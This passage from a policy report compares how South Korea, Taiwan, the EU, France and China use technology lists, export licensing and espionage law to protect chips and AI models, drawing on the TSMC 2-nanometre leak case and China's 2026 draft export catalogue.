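3. They contact officials, spread information, or provide money or other benefits.

The duty to notify wouldn't apply to a spy who asks an engineer for model weights, because the spy isn't trying to influence an election or a policy. Police also proposed punishing foreign agents who use deception or threats that existing criminal law doesn't cover, whether or not they have notified anyone. Their examples of such tactics included the two cases involving company employees. But Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that the British, Canadian and Australian offences police cited concern interference in politics and government. If Japan copies those offences closely, prosecutors will still have to use trade-secret law against a foreign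 agent who lies to an AI engineer to obtain weights.

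## Core-technology laws in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan each publish a list of technologies that the government considers too important to lose. The law imposes duties and heavier criminal penalties relating to listed technologies, even those a private company developed with its own money. Japan's clearance law does not cover such private technology.

Under South Korea's list, a company may need permission to sell its own listed technology abroad or to accept a foreign buyer. Taiwan's list mainly lets prosecutors seek longer sentences for stealing a listed secret. Both governments drew up their lists with manufacturing in mind, especially chips, and have barely begun to apply them to AI models.

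### How South Korea lists a technology

The older of the two South Korean laws, which dates from 2006, is the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023). It aims to stop vital technologies from reaching foreign countries or companies without the government's knowledge. The trade minister designates "national core technologies" after a committee examines the candidates. A technology qualifies if its loss abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The minister must keep the list as short as possible and takes into account Korea's market share and the state of research in the field.

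The entries are narrow. For example, the ministry added one in 2021 for image sensors of one micrometre or less, a specialty of Samsung and SK Hynix (Moon, *Addition of National Core Technologies Including Samsung and SK Ultra-Small Image Sensors*). The list then had 71 technologies in 12 fields. It had 76 after the ministry added four and removed three from the nuclear sector in July 2024 (Asia Economy, *New Designation of 'National Core Technologies' Including Hydrogen Power Generation*).

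A company that isn't sure whether its technology is on the list can ask the ministry. Companies used to be able to avoid an assessment by not requesting one. Under amendments that parliament passed in December 2024, the authorities can order an assessment, and companies found to hold core technology must register, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. Holders must also restrict access to the technology and sign confidentiality agreements with the specialists who work on it.

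The newer law, the National High-Tech Strategic Industries Act, took effect in August 2022. It created a second, shorter list of "strategic technologies", chosen by a committee under the prime minister. The first 15 covered chips, displays and batteries. The Act offers companies help with infrastructure, permits and training in return for tighter controls, which gives them some reason to want their technology listed.

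### When an owner needs permission

The steps the owner of a listed technology must take before a foreign deal depend on which list the technology is on and, for core technologies, on who paid for the research.

| Type of technology | Selling or licensing it abroad | Foreign takeover of the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology developed with state research money | Approval | Approval |
| Core technology developed privately | Advance notice | Advance notice |
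| Strategic technology under the 2022 Act | Approval, whoever paid | Approval, whoever paid |

Even when a company only has to give notice of a deal, the ministry can forbid the deal or order the company to undo it if the minister decides that it would seriously harm national security. The company can go ahead unless the ministry objects, whereas a company that needs approval must wait until the ministry grants it. The ministry normally has 45 days to decide on an application for approval, not counting time spent on technical examination.

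Companies can still pass technology to foreigners in ways these rules do not cover. *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대* (주, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the government announced plans to extend reviews to two of them. One is the sale or closure of a Korean company's subsidiary abroad, which may hold listed technology of its own. The other is a takeover by a foreign buyer acting through a company registered in Korea. The government also wants power to order companies to fix security weaknesses that its inspectors find. It planned to put these changes into bills amending both Acts that month.

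### Penalties since July 2025

In South Korea, anyone who leaks a core technology for use abroad faces a fine and at least three years in prison. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), the maximum fine was due to rise from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion (a little under $5 million) on 22 July 2025. The cap on punitive damages, which a court can award to the victim on top of its actual loss, rose at the same time from three times the loss to five. For strategic technologies, the minimum prison term is five years.

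A less noticed change to the intent requirement may matter more in court. Prosecutors previously had to prove that the accused meant the technology to be used abroad. Since the amendment, they have only had to prove that the accused knew it would be, according to Bloominglobal's *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025). An engineer who sold files to a middleman without caring where they went could have escaped conviction under the old law.

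Neither version requires a link to a foreign government, the element missing in the American espionage case against Linwei Ding. A Korean prosecutor with similar evidence would have had to show that the stolen designs were on the list and that Ding knew they were intended for use in China. His pitches to investors there would have made his knowledge fairly easy to prove.

Prosecutors can sometimes choose between several laws. South Korea has also amended the espionage provisions of its Criminal Act, which used to cover only spying for an enemy state, in practice North Korea. The law firm Hwawoo warns that the espionage, strategic-industry, technology-protection and trade-secret laws now overlap closely, and advises companies to work out in advance which law applies to each kind of information they hold. The National Intelligence Service says it will treat unauthorised disclosure of sensitive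 information as serious espionage.

### Limits on key specialists

The 2022 Act also tries to control hiring, which most British and Japanese instruments do not cover. A company that holds a strategic technology can ask the trade ministry to designate important employees as specialists. It can then sign contracts with them that bar them from joining foreign competitors for a set time. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the ministry for records of when a specialist left and re-entered Korea.

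The company needs the specialist's consent to get their border records, which show that someone flew out but not whom they met. An engineer who is secretly negotiating with a Chinese chipmaker has good reason to refuse, so a sensible employer would ask early, when it offers a promotion or a pay rise. The restriction on changing jobs is only contractual, and Korean courts can refuse to enforce it if it lasts too long, covers too much or gives the employee nothing in return.

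In meetings with officials, companies also asked for information that would let them check whether departing staff had joined a competitor, and for incentives to keep people. 주 reported that the government promised in October to consider both, while interfering as little as possible with constitutional rights such as the freedom to choose one's occupation. The government has good reason to be careful, because an engineer with 20 years' experience in a single process may have no other potential employer in Korea, and a long ban on foreign work would leave that engineer with almost no bargaining power over pay.

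### Taiwan's offences

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in May 2022 to create two crimes involving trade secrets in "national core key technologies". The more serious is economic espionage, which means taking or misusing such a secret for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, hostile forces abroad, or a body that any of them controls. It carries up to 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026, in *Investing In... 2026*). The law covers theft, fraud, coercion and unauthorised copying, as well as the use or disclosure of secrets obtained in these ways (Taipei Times, 2023).

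The other crime is obtaining or misusing the secret while intending to use it outside Taiwan, which is punishable by three to ten years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that the accused worked for a foreign power, so the offence can cover a thief who sells to a private company in a friendly country.

Neither crime could be prosecuted at first, because the government hadn't yet published a list of protected technologies. Members of the Taiwan Statebuilding Party held a news conference to demand that it act. The amendments took effect only when the National Science and Technology Council listed the first 22 technologies in December 2023 (Taipei Times, 2023). Until then, for about 18 months, someone who stole a chip process risked only the ordinary penalties for stealing trade secrets. Taiwanese chip companies had complained for years that Chinese competitors were stealing their secrets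 and illegally recruiting their engineers (Taipei Times, 2023).

The list has grown every year since then. It reached 32 items on 31 December 2024, and Chuang and Chan report in *Taiwan expands list of core national technologies to strengthen trade secret protection* that it reached 42 in late 2025. On 11 November 2026 the council proposed 46 items and promised a final version by the end of the year.

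Unlike South Korea's list, Taiwan's doesn't require the owner of a technology to ask permission before exporting it. Kim Mi-yong, a former official at the US Department of Commerce, criticised this in 2024. Kim pointed out that the list doesn't match the Foreign Trade Act, under which Taiwanese exporters need permits, so a technology can be on the list without being subject to export control. The council replied that the list exists to stop foreigners from stealing trade secrets, according to Taipei Times (2024). That is accurate but doesn't answer the objection, since a company can also lose a technology by selling it. Taiwan relies on other rules to control such sales, including reviews of overseas investment.

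### Approval for travel to mainland China

People who work on government-funded research into listed core technologies, or who did so within the past three years, need official permission to visit mainland China, as Mao and colleagues explain. The rule applies only when more than half of the funding is public, according to ThePrint.

The funding agency decides whether a project involves a listed technology. It then sends the immigration agency the names of the project leader and everyone with access to the technical secrets, according to Academia Sinica (2025), Taiwan's national academy, which must apply the rules to its own researchers. A person who travels without approval can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million.

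Because of the funding test, the rule does not cover most of Taiwan's valuable secrets. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and Apple, pays for its own research. Its engineers therefore don't need permission to visit family in Shanghai, though a university researcher who knows far less may need it if they work on a publicly funded chip project. When the first list came out, an official told reporters that manufacturers expected no effect on their business, and the funding test is probably why. China, by contrast, restricts the travel of some staff at private AI companies.

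### Korean leaks and sentences

South Korea has better statistics than Taiwan, although they come from several bodies that count different things. The trade ministry recorded 14 leaks of industrial technology to foreign countries in 2019 and 23 in 2023. Police figures are higher because they also include ordinary trade secrets. Police handled 179 cases of technology leakage in 2025, up from 123 the year before, and arrested 378 people. Most of the 2025 cases were domestic. Only 33 involved another country, which in 18 cases was China. The trade ministry justified tougher penalties by pointing to the growing number of people caught working for Chinese and other foreign companies (The Korea Times, 2024).

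These figures count only what the authorities found, so an increase may mean more theft, more police officers looking for it, or more companies willing to report it.

Few defendants used to go to prison. In 2021, courts of first instance decided 33 cases under the technology protection Act. They acquitted in 20, imposed suspended sentences in nine and imposed prison terms in only two. The average sentence for leaking trade secrets abroad was about 15 months in 2022. A three-year minimum sentence for core technology is of little use if judges acquit or decide that the stolen information wasn't a listed technology.

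South Korea's sentencing guidelines became stricter in July 2024. The standard prison term for ordinary trade-secret theft within the country rose from 8–24 months to 10–36 months, according to *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea*, an article in Managing IP sponsored by a law firm. The standard term for leaking core technology abroad is now three to seven years. In February 2025, a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT.

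The government wants to go further, and its October 2026 plan proposes higher sentencing ranges, guidelines for fines, and damages that at least cover the victim's development costs. The plan would also let judges ask the trade ministry whether stolen information counts as protected technology, which should reduce acquittals on the ground that it doesn't. Defendants may reasonably object that the ministry is not neutral, since it writes the list of protected technologies and is seeking investigative powers for its own officials.

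### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre process

The main test of Taiwan's law is a case involving TSMC. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes machines for chip factories. Tokyo Electron wanted to supply more of the etching machines for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then the most advanced in the world. Prosecutors alleged that Chen asked former colleagues for confidential details of the process, and that they photographed the details for him. Tokyo Electron could use the details to adjust its machines to pass TSMC's tests.

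TSMC noticed unusual access to files and reported it to the authorities. By early August 2025 prosecutors had arrested six people. Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee of its Taipei unit and promised to cooperate, and its shares fell by more than 4% in the days after the news, according to Fortune (2025).

On 27 August prosecutors indicted Chen Li-ming and two TSMC engineers under the National Security Act and sought a 14-year prison sentence for Chen. They charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit in December and later charged another TSMC engineer and a second Tokyo Electron employee.

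On 27 April 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison. Three other former TSMC employees received between two and six years, and a former Tokyo Electron employee received ten months, suspended for three years (Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News). The judges cited the risk to national security as the reason for the long sentence and fined Tokyo Electron for failing to supervise its staff (The Online Citizen, *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak of advanced 2nm chip*, 2026). The fine was NT$150 million, or $4.8 million (Newsday, 2026). Tokyo Electron maintained that no confidential data had leaked (Monica Chen, *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*, 2026). The company had earlier said that its own investigation found no sign of the information reaching outsiders, which does not rule out its employee having obtained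 it.

Nobody in the case was working for China or any other government. The buyer was a long-standing supplier from a friendly country, and it wanted the secrets so that it could sell machines to TSMC, the company they came from. Prosecutors could have brought an ordinary trade-secrets case, but the list allowed them to treat a commercial shortcut as a threat to the nation. A ten-year sentence is frightening for an engineer, but the fine is small for a company with sales of around $16 billion a year, which was probably much more worried about the damage to its relationship with TSMC.

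The case also went quickly, with less than nine months between the arrests and the verdicts. One reason is that it took little argument to establish that the 2-nanometre technology was on the December 2023 list, which included chip processes of 14 nanometres and below.

### Which AI technologies are on the lists

Korea's core-technology list doesn't appear to contain an entry for training general-purpose AI models. It does protect the memory chips that AI computers need, in which Samsung and SK Hynix lead the world. AI is on a separate list, the science ministry's 12 national strategic technologies, described in Financial News' *Ministry of Science and ICT to Refine '12 National Strategic Technologies'* (2025). The government uses that list to decide where to spend research money, and it carries none of the export controls or prison terms of the 2022 Act. The ministry's 2026 plans for the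 list included training programmes in AI and help for foreign researchers who want to settle in Korea (The Korea Times (2026)).

In Taiwan, too, the AI-related items on the list have mostly been hardware. The ten additions that the council proposed in November 2024 included the design of high-performance chips of the kind used for AI (Taipei Times (2024)). The draft of November 2026 adds four items and changes six. The broadcaster SETN lists AI among the fields these items cover, along with semiconductors, space, defence, drones and biotechnology, while DIGITIMES (2026) mentions satellites first among the four additions. China goes further by including AI techniques themselves in its export catalogue.

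### A chip process and a training method

The technology in the 14-nanometre entry is easy to list, partly because engineers and judges can agree roughly what the entry means. The entry also covered TSMC's 2-nanometre process without any change when mass production began about two years after the list appeared. A competitor that learned the process would still need years and many billions of dollars to build a factory, so the secret keeps its value long enough for a court to protect it.

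A method for training AI models has none of these advantages. Suppose a government had decided to list "reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning" in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model built this way. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a similar method with its R1 model, and other researchers started to reproduce it within days. Taiwan's council revises its list about once a year, so it might have added the technique only after it was public.

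Officials could describe AI by a number, as they do with chips, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, but the number would soon be out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved every eight months the computing that language models needed for a given level of performance. If that rate continues, the requirement will fall by nearly two-thirds between annual revisions. A threshold that covered the best models in the first year would miss equally good ones in the second, while a lower threshold would soon cover much of the industry.

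Wider wording, such as "unpublished methods for training advanced AI models", would avoid this problem. Taiwan's law could accommodate it fairly well, since the law protects only trade secrets and a method stops being one when it is published. But the people bound by the law would have trouble knowing what it prohibited. An engineer who leaves an AI developer takes away hundreds of small lessons about data, settings and failed experiments, most of them variations on published work. A court would have to separate the secrets from the engineer's general skill, and its answer could decide whether the engineer went to prison for several years. The judges in the TSMC case did not have to make that distinction because the case involved photographs.

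Korea's law would be harder to apply, because it also restricts the technology's owner. The government plans to put 4.7 trillion won (more than $3 billion) into developing a frontier model, according to *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026). If the trade ministry made such models a core technology, this public funding would put them in the category that needs approval, so a developer would have to apply before licensing its model to a customer in Japan. It would presumably also have to apply before publishing the weights, since people in any country could download them and officials would have no specific foreign partner to check. Yet the teams in the first round of Korea's national AI programme committed to releasing their models openly, so the trade ministry would be restricting models that another ministry had funded.

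Taiwan's TAIDE, a publicly funded language model, is a similar case. Its developers built it on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and published the result, so it contains little that a spy could steal.

### Complaints about delay and job moves

Outside AI, Korean makers of botulinum toxin, the substance in anti-wrinkle injections, have campaigned for years to have their technology removed from the core-technology list. They argue that it is widely available abroad and that reviews delay exports and foreign investment. The government's best reply is that it does remove technologies from the list, as it did with the three nuclear technologies in 2024, and that companies with privately funded technology normally only have to notify it.

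Delay would hurt an AI developer more than it hurts a chipmaker. A 45-day review would take up a quarter of the commercial life of a model that competitors will overtake in six months, but only a small fraction of the ten years for which a chipmaking process will earn money.

Korean employers would like to know where their staff go when they leave, but engineers want to be free to change jobs. AI researchers can leave more easily than most, since foreign companies compete for them and their work is not tied to a particular factory. If a developer in Seoul asks recruits to accept limits on foreign employment, the best of them may start their careers in California instead. The government recognises this in its talk of incentives. Better pay and access to more computing power would keep some researchers in Korea without checks on their border records.

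Unreleased model weights would suit a list of core technologies much better than methods do, because weights are stored in a file and a court can establish whether someone copied it. Listing them would raise the penalty for dishonest insiders but would not address distillation. It would not restrict research or publication either, provided the law, like Taiwan's, left the owner free to sell the weights.

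The other asset is AI trained on industrial secrets. If a chipmaker trains a model on its production data to find faults or raise the share of working chips, anyone who steals the model could learn a good deal about the process. The existing entries for chip processes arguably cover such a model already. Both countries have far more industrial secrets to protect than secrets about language models.

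## The European Union's economic security strategy and its assessment of AI

South Korea and Taiwan can imprison people for leaking a technology on their lists. The European Union also has a list, with AI near the top, but it carries no penalties and doesn't require anyone to ask permission before a sale. The EU's treaties give it control of trade policy but leave national security to the 27 member states, so on security the European Commission, the EU's executive, mostly assesses risks, makes recommendations and coordinates governments.

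The EU can pass binding laws with a security purpose if it bases them on its powers over trade and the single market. It did so in 2026 with a new regulation on screening foreign investment, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026). The EU and its member states share control of exports. An EU regulation lists the "dual-use" technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) that need an export licence, and national officials decide who gets one.

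### The strategy and the list

The European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented the *European Economic Security Strategy* in June 2023. It describes four risks: fragile supply chains, attacks on infrastructure, economic pressure from other governments, and the leakage of technology. Leakage, which includes espionage, matters most to AI developers, and the Commission gave AI as an example of a technology that could strengthen a hostile army if it leaked. The Commission planned to strengthen European industry, protect it from these risks and work with friendly countries. It promised to keep any measures proportionate and precisely targeted. Agence Europe's *European Commission lays foundations for discussions on strengthening EU’s economic security* reported that member states disagreed about controls on exports and investment, so the main aim at that stage was to start a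 debate.

The list followed on 3 October 2023. In the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023), officials named ten areas and asked governments to assess four of them by the end of the year: advanced chips, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology. They chose the four using three criteria:

1. The technology could greatly improve performance, or bring radical change, in many sectors.
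2. It has both civilian and military uses, and someone could use it to undermine peace.
3. Someone could misuse it to violate human rights.

The Commission's published case for including AI is two sentences long. In it, the Commission groups AI with high-performance computing, cloud computing and data analytics, and says that these technologies have many dual uses and great transformative potential. That covers the first two criteria. The Commission didn't explain how AI met the third, although mass surveillance would have been an easy example.

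### How officials assessed AI, and what they kept secret

The Commission and the member states were to make the assessment together, with help from experts and companies. They could begin by narrowing "AI" to the parts that mattered most. For each risk, they had to estimate its likelihood and the damage it would do to the EU. They also had to identify the likely attackers, trace the supply chain, look for chokepoints, and work out which European companies were ahead and by how much. For Mistral, a developer based in Paris, they might have noted that it had unpublished methods worth stealing, depended on American chips, and employed researchers who could easily find work in California.

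The assessment was not supposed to be specific to any country. This fits poorly with the instruction to identify attackers and consider geopolitics, but it probably made participation easier for governments with different views of China.

In May 2024, almost five months after the deadline for the assessments, EU governments were still referring to results that would come "when finalised". The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), published that December, listed AI among the four technologies already assessed.

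The list, the criteria and the method are public, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published even a summary of what it found about AI. The 2023 recommendation provided for officials to classify the final document. There are good reasons to keep the findings secret, since a ranked list of European laboratories' weak points would be very useful to a spy, and companies would be less frank if they expected their answers to be published. But Mistral can't fix a weakness if officials find it and don't tell the company. Outsiders also can't judge whether the assessment added anything to RAND's public lists of ways to steal weights and methods.

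### What followed, and whom it binds

Most of the measures that came after the strategy are addressed to governments, and most are voluntary.

| Date | Measure | Addressed to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Recommendation on research security | Member states and the Commission | No |
| January 2025 | Recommendation on outbound investment | Member states | No, but a state may choose to make companies report |
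| December 2025 | Communication on economic security | Parliament and member states | No; it sets out the Commission's plans |
| June 2026 | Regulation on screening foreign investment | Member states and investors | Yes |
| December 2026 | Proposed European Research Area Act | Parliament and member states, which must agree on it | Not unless they adopt it |

#### Research security

The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on enhancing research security* (2024), adopted by the member states' ministers, is mainly for universities and other non-profit research bodies. Its motto is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". If a foreign institute offers to work with a French university's AI laboratory, the university should consider its own weaknesses (such as dependence on foreign money), how sensitive the research is, the partner's country, and the partner itself, including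 any military links. The ministers also suggested limiting access to sensitive laboratories and checking job applicants more carefully.

*Adoption of Council recommendation on research security* (2024), by ACA, an association for international education, notes that none of this is compulsory. For companies, including start-ups and university spin-offs, the ministers asked governments only to help develop guidance. The Commission is preparing a centre of expertise and an online platform to help universities check foreign partners. ACA expects both in 2027.

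The Commission has more power over research it funds. It can keep organisations controlled from certain countries out of some projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. It can also object to a recipient transferring results to certain countries outside the EU. Like the Japanese grant conditions, these rules affect only those who accept the funding.

#### Investment abroad

The *Commission Recommendation on reviewing outbound investments in technology areas* (2025) covers European companies that take technology out of the EU by investing elsewhere. Member states had not been collecting data on such deals systematically, so the European Commission asked them to examine transactions going back to January 2021. The definition of AI is much narrower than in 2023, covering generative systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and those that learn largely from biological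 data or serve biotechnology, space or defence.

If Mistral set up a joint venture in Abu Dhabi to train a large model and sent ten engineers there, French officials would record the venture's ownership, value and technology, and what had been agreed about licences and key staff. They would then consider, for instance, whether the Emirates already had the technology. If they found a danger, they could use existing export controls, but the recommendation gives them no new power to stop the deal. They would not review anything if a company in Abu Dhabi hired the same ten engineers directly, because no European company would have invested abroad.

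Governments had until 30 June 2026 to report their findings, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published its conclusions. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes progress towards an EU-wide system as gradual because investment policy is still mainly a national matter.

#### The plans of December 2025 and the laws of 2026

In a December 2025 communication, the European Commission promised to use its existing powers more actively. It also wanted to "explore" a trial scheme to find start-ups at risk of a hostile foreign takeover and introduce them to European investors. It suggested financial help for companies that might fail after a government had blocked their investor. This would fill a gap, because a veto keeps the technology in Europe only if the company survives. The communication includes a worked example for quantum technology but not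 for AI. In the quantum example, officials map the important companies, track foreign partnerships and coordinate a quick response to takeovers and leaks.

Apart from the investment regulation, the main legislative step of 2026 was the European Research Area Act, which the Commission proposed in early December. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, had promised a year earlier to use the act to put research security into law, according to the European Commission's *Commission announces new measures to strengthen research security* (2025). The *ERA Act proposal* (2026) from EU-LIFE, an alliance of research institutes, calls it the first proposed EU regulation dedicated to a single market for research. Most member states had previously rejected binding law in this area, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ERA Act*, so they may well weaken the proposal.

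### What Mistral gets from the EU

The most useful EU protection for Mistral's secrets is a 2016 directive that predates the strategy. It requires every member state to let companies sue over stolen trade secrets, provided they took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Mistral could ask a court in Paris or Berlin to stop a competitor from using a stolen training method. The AI Act also requires developers to secure their riskiest models, but they must do the work and pay for it themselves. A European cyber security standard for AI offers voluntary guidance on how to do this.

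EU export controls add little protection for Mistral. The dual-use list doesn't appear to have a general entry for the weights of commercial language models, and Mistral publishes many of its weights anyway. The investment rules are more relevant, although the French government decides whether a foreign company may buy Mistral. The company has also raised European money without the Commission's proposed investor matchmaking. In September 2025, the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML invested €1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder.

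### France's restricted zones

The French government can do much more through its regime for protecting the nation's scientific and technical potential, known as PPST, which took its present form in 2011 and 2012. A secretariat under the prime minister coordinates the regime, and ministries apply it in their own fields. They look for knowledge that in the wrong hands could damage the French economy, strengthen a foreign army, spread weapons of mass destruction or help terrorists.

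To protect such knowledge, a ministry can create a restricted zone (*zone à régime restrictif*) in a public laboratory or a private company. People who want to work, study or do an internship there need permission from the head of the organisation, who can't give it unless the ministry approves. Under Article 413-7 of the penal code, anyone who enters without permission risks six months in prison and a fine of €7,500.

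Mistral could ask for a zone around the team that trains its unreleased models. Whether it already has one doesn't appear to be public. If it did, a researcher from abroad who accepted a job on the team would have to wait while officials checked their background, and couldn't join if the ministry objected. The company would in effect get a government check on the people who handle its commercial secrets, which Japan's clearance law doesn't offer. But Mistral could lose a good recruit during the wait if a London laboratory was willing to make an offer the same week.

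French criminal law is also stricter about foreign buyers than the American law used against Linwei Ding. Article 411-6 sets a maximum sentence of 15 years for giving a foreign state or company information whose use could harm the nation's fundamental interests. If someone sold one of Mistral's training methods to a foreign company, prosecutors wouldn't have to link the buyer to a government, but they would have to convince a court that the loss could harm France as well as Mistral's shareholders.

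A restricted zone controls who enters a site but does little to stop information from leaving by other routes. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of the company's older models. Controlling entry to Mistral's Paris offices would not have prevented the leak, because the customer already had the file. A zone also does not address resignations or distillation, and neither the EU nor France has a specific system for preventing them.

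French protection also doesn't extend to people or projects that move elsewhere in the EU. If a Mistral engineer moves to a laboratory in another member state, as EU law entitles EU citizens to do, the new employer may have nothing like a restricted zone. The Commission's first survey of national research security policies found that some countries were much further ahead than others, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils first science diplomacy strategy as research security risks rise*. Zaharieva was referring to this problem when she said there could be "no weak links" in a research area without borders.

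### Too slow, or too closed?

Francesca Ghiretti, who works on China and Europe at RAND, thinks the EU has yet to move from technical defences to a strategy in its dealings with China. Her view appears in 虎嗅网's *81%在欧中企感到不安* (2026), a Chinese article that otherwise expresses the opposite concern. The record of the AI assessment supports her view. Governments agreed to finish it in three months, needed at least five more and perhaps up to two years, and have not made public any resulting measure designed to protect AI developers. But the Commission is not solely to blame, since member states wanted to keep these powers and had not even collected the data on outbound investment.

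The Chinese article calls the EU's policies strongly protectionist. It cites a business chamber's finding that 81% of Chinese companies in the EU felt more uncertain. That figure comes from a report for 2024–25, so it can't measure the effect of the December 2025 plans, and companies can feel uncertain for many reasons. The article's best evidence concerns other industries, such as a proposal to require up to 70% European content in products like cars and solar panels. Lawyers writing on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog make a milder objection. They accept that the outbound recommendation is not binding but warn that it may undermine free trade and the free movement of capital. That could happen if it led to a law, or if companies dropped harmless deals to avoid the paperwork.

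Scientists have more reason to worry, because even voluntary rules can change how a cautious university behaves. An administrator who may be blamed for a leak, but gets no credit for a successful partnership, will tend to refuse partnerships. The 2024 recommendation is meant to prevent this by calling on governments to protect academic freedom, avoid discrimination and judge risks whatever country they come from. The December 2025 communication is less careful, saying that officials will pay attention to the possible risk from foreign workers in strategic industries and foreign students of science and technology. Yet the December 2026 research proposals are partly meant to attract more talent from outside the EU, as News.at's *EU will mehr ausländische Talente anlocken* (2026) reports. Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom*, find the proposed Act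 encouraging but want researchers to keep up the pressure while it goes through the legislative process.

The Commission answers both kinds of critic that Europe can stay open only if it deals with the risks of openness, and that it should identify those risks before it restricts anyone. This is persuasive on outbound investment, where a ban based on no data could have done a lot of harm for no benefit. It is less persuasive on AI, where the Commission has had its assessment for at least a year. Without a new law, it could brief developers on the findings that concern them or publish a short version that omits company names.

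The EU also has few AI developers. Agence Europe (2026) reported in June that a Commission study of 2,900 AI models found only 30 from the EU. A full set of controls would be hard to justify for such a small group.

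## China's licensing of AI technology exports

China also has a list of sensitive technologies, and unlike the EU's, it has legal force. Companies need permission to export some listed technologies and may not export others at all. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry maintain the list, called the export catalogue. In October 2026 they proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including the largest language models. The additions are still a draft, but companies must already register before exporting any technology in the draft.

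### Prohibited, restricted and free

Chinese law sorts technology into three classes. Companies may not export prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export restricted technology. They can export all other technology without a licence, although they normally have to register the contract. Exporting includes selling a patent, licensing a method and giving technical help, so a company can export technology without shipping anything.

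To export a restricted technology, its owner applies to the commerce department of its province, which considers the effect on trade while the science department examines the technology. The departments have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, the owner receives a letter of intent, which it needs before it can begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer. After signing a contract, the owner applies for the export licence, which can take another 15 working days. The two stages can add nine weeks to a deal.

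Officials can confiscate the proceeds of an unlicensed export, fine the company up to five times that amount and withdraw its right to trade abroad. Prosecutors can bring charges in serious cases, and the people responsible may face exit bans.

### The TikTok precedent

In August 2020 President Donald Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. Microsoft and Oracle were interested in buying it. On 28 August, during the sale talks, MOFCOM and the science ministry revised the export catalogue for the first time in 12 years. One new entry in the restricted class was technology for "personalised information push services based on data analysis", which describes the system that picks the next video for each TikTok user. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance might need a licence and should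 consider suspending the talks. ByteDance said it would follow the rules.

The revision affected 53 entries, most of which had nothing to do with TikTok, so officials must have been preparing much of it already. But the new entry gave Beijing a veto over the most valuable part of the sale. That sale fell through, partly because American courts blocked Trump's orders. When ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business in January 2026, it licensed the algorithm to the new joint venture instead of selling it. Officials could allow this without changing the catalogue because they had restricted the technology rather than prohibited it.

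### Talks with developers

In July 2026 the research firm Trivium China discussed reports that MOFCOM had been talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) about export controls. It thought the talks could change how Chinese developers release model weights. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, wrote that Beijing seemed to be moving towards limiting foreigners' access to its best models. Two weeks later Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that officials were considering controls on weights, training data and chip designs.

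In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gave more detail. According to its article *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, officials began drafting in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry associations and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said that officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' requests. Yuyuan Tantian has an obvious interest in presenting the process as friendly. But the draft does not restrict foreigners' online access to Chinese models, as developers with foreign customers would have asked.

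### Announcement No. 48

MOFCOM and the science ministry published the draft on 16 October 2026 in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 of them and restrict exports of the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries don't appear to have issued a final version by early December. In 2025, they took about six months to finalise a draft of the catalogue.

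The draft would prohibit the export of several AI technologies:

- large models trained on core data, the most strictly protected class in China's data law
- high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work
- AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it

The restricted class would include models of any size trained on important data, the less strictly protected of the two protected classes of data. It would also include the most capable models and agents, the design of AI chips, and the fast connections that join chips into large clusters. AI that helps people find software flaws would be restricted rather than prohibited, presumably because defenders need it as much as attackers do.

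#### The duty to register

None of these technologies needs a licence under the draft until the ministries adopt it. The duty to register is separate and took effect on the day of the announcement. It will last until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company that wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on MOFCOM's website if:

1. it is transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
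2. it is licensing technology held in China for use abroad
3. the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, is changing to a foreign entity
4. MOFCOM has expressly told it to register for some other reason.

Before exporting, the company must register, identify itself and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The announcement doesn't require the company to wait for approval, and it sets no penalty of its own for failing to register.

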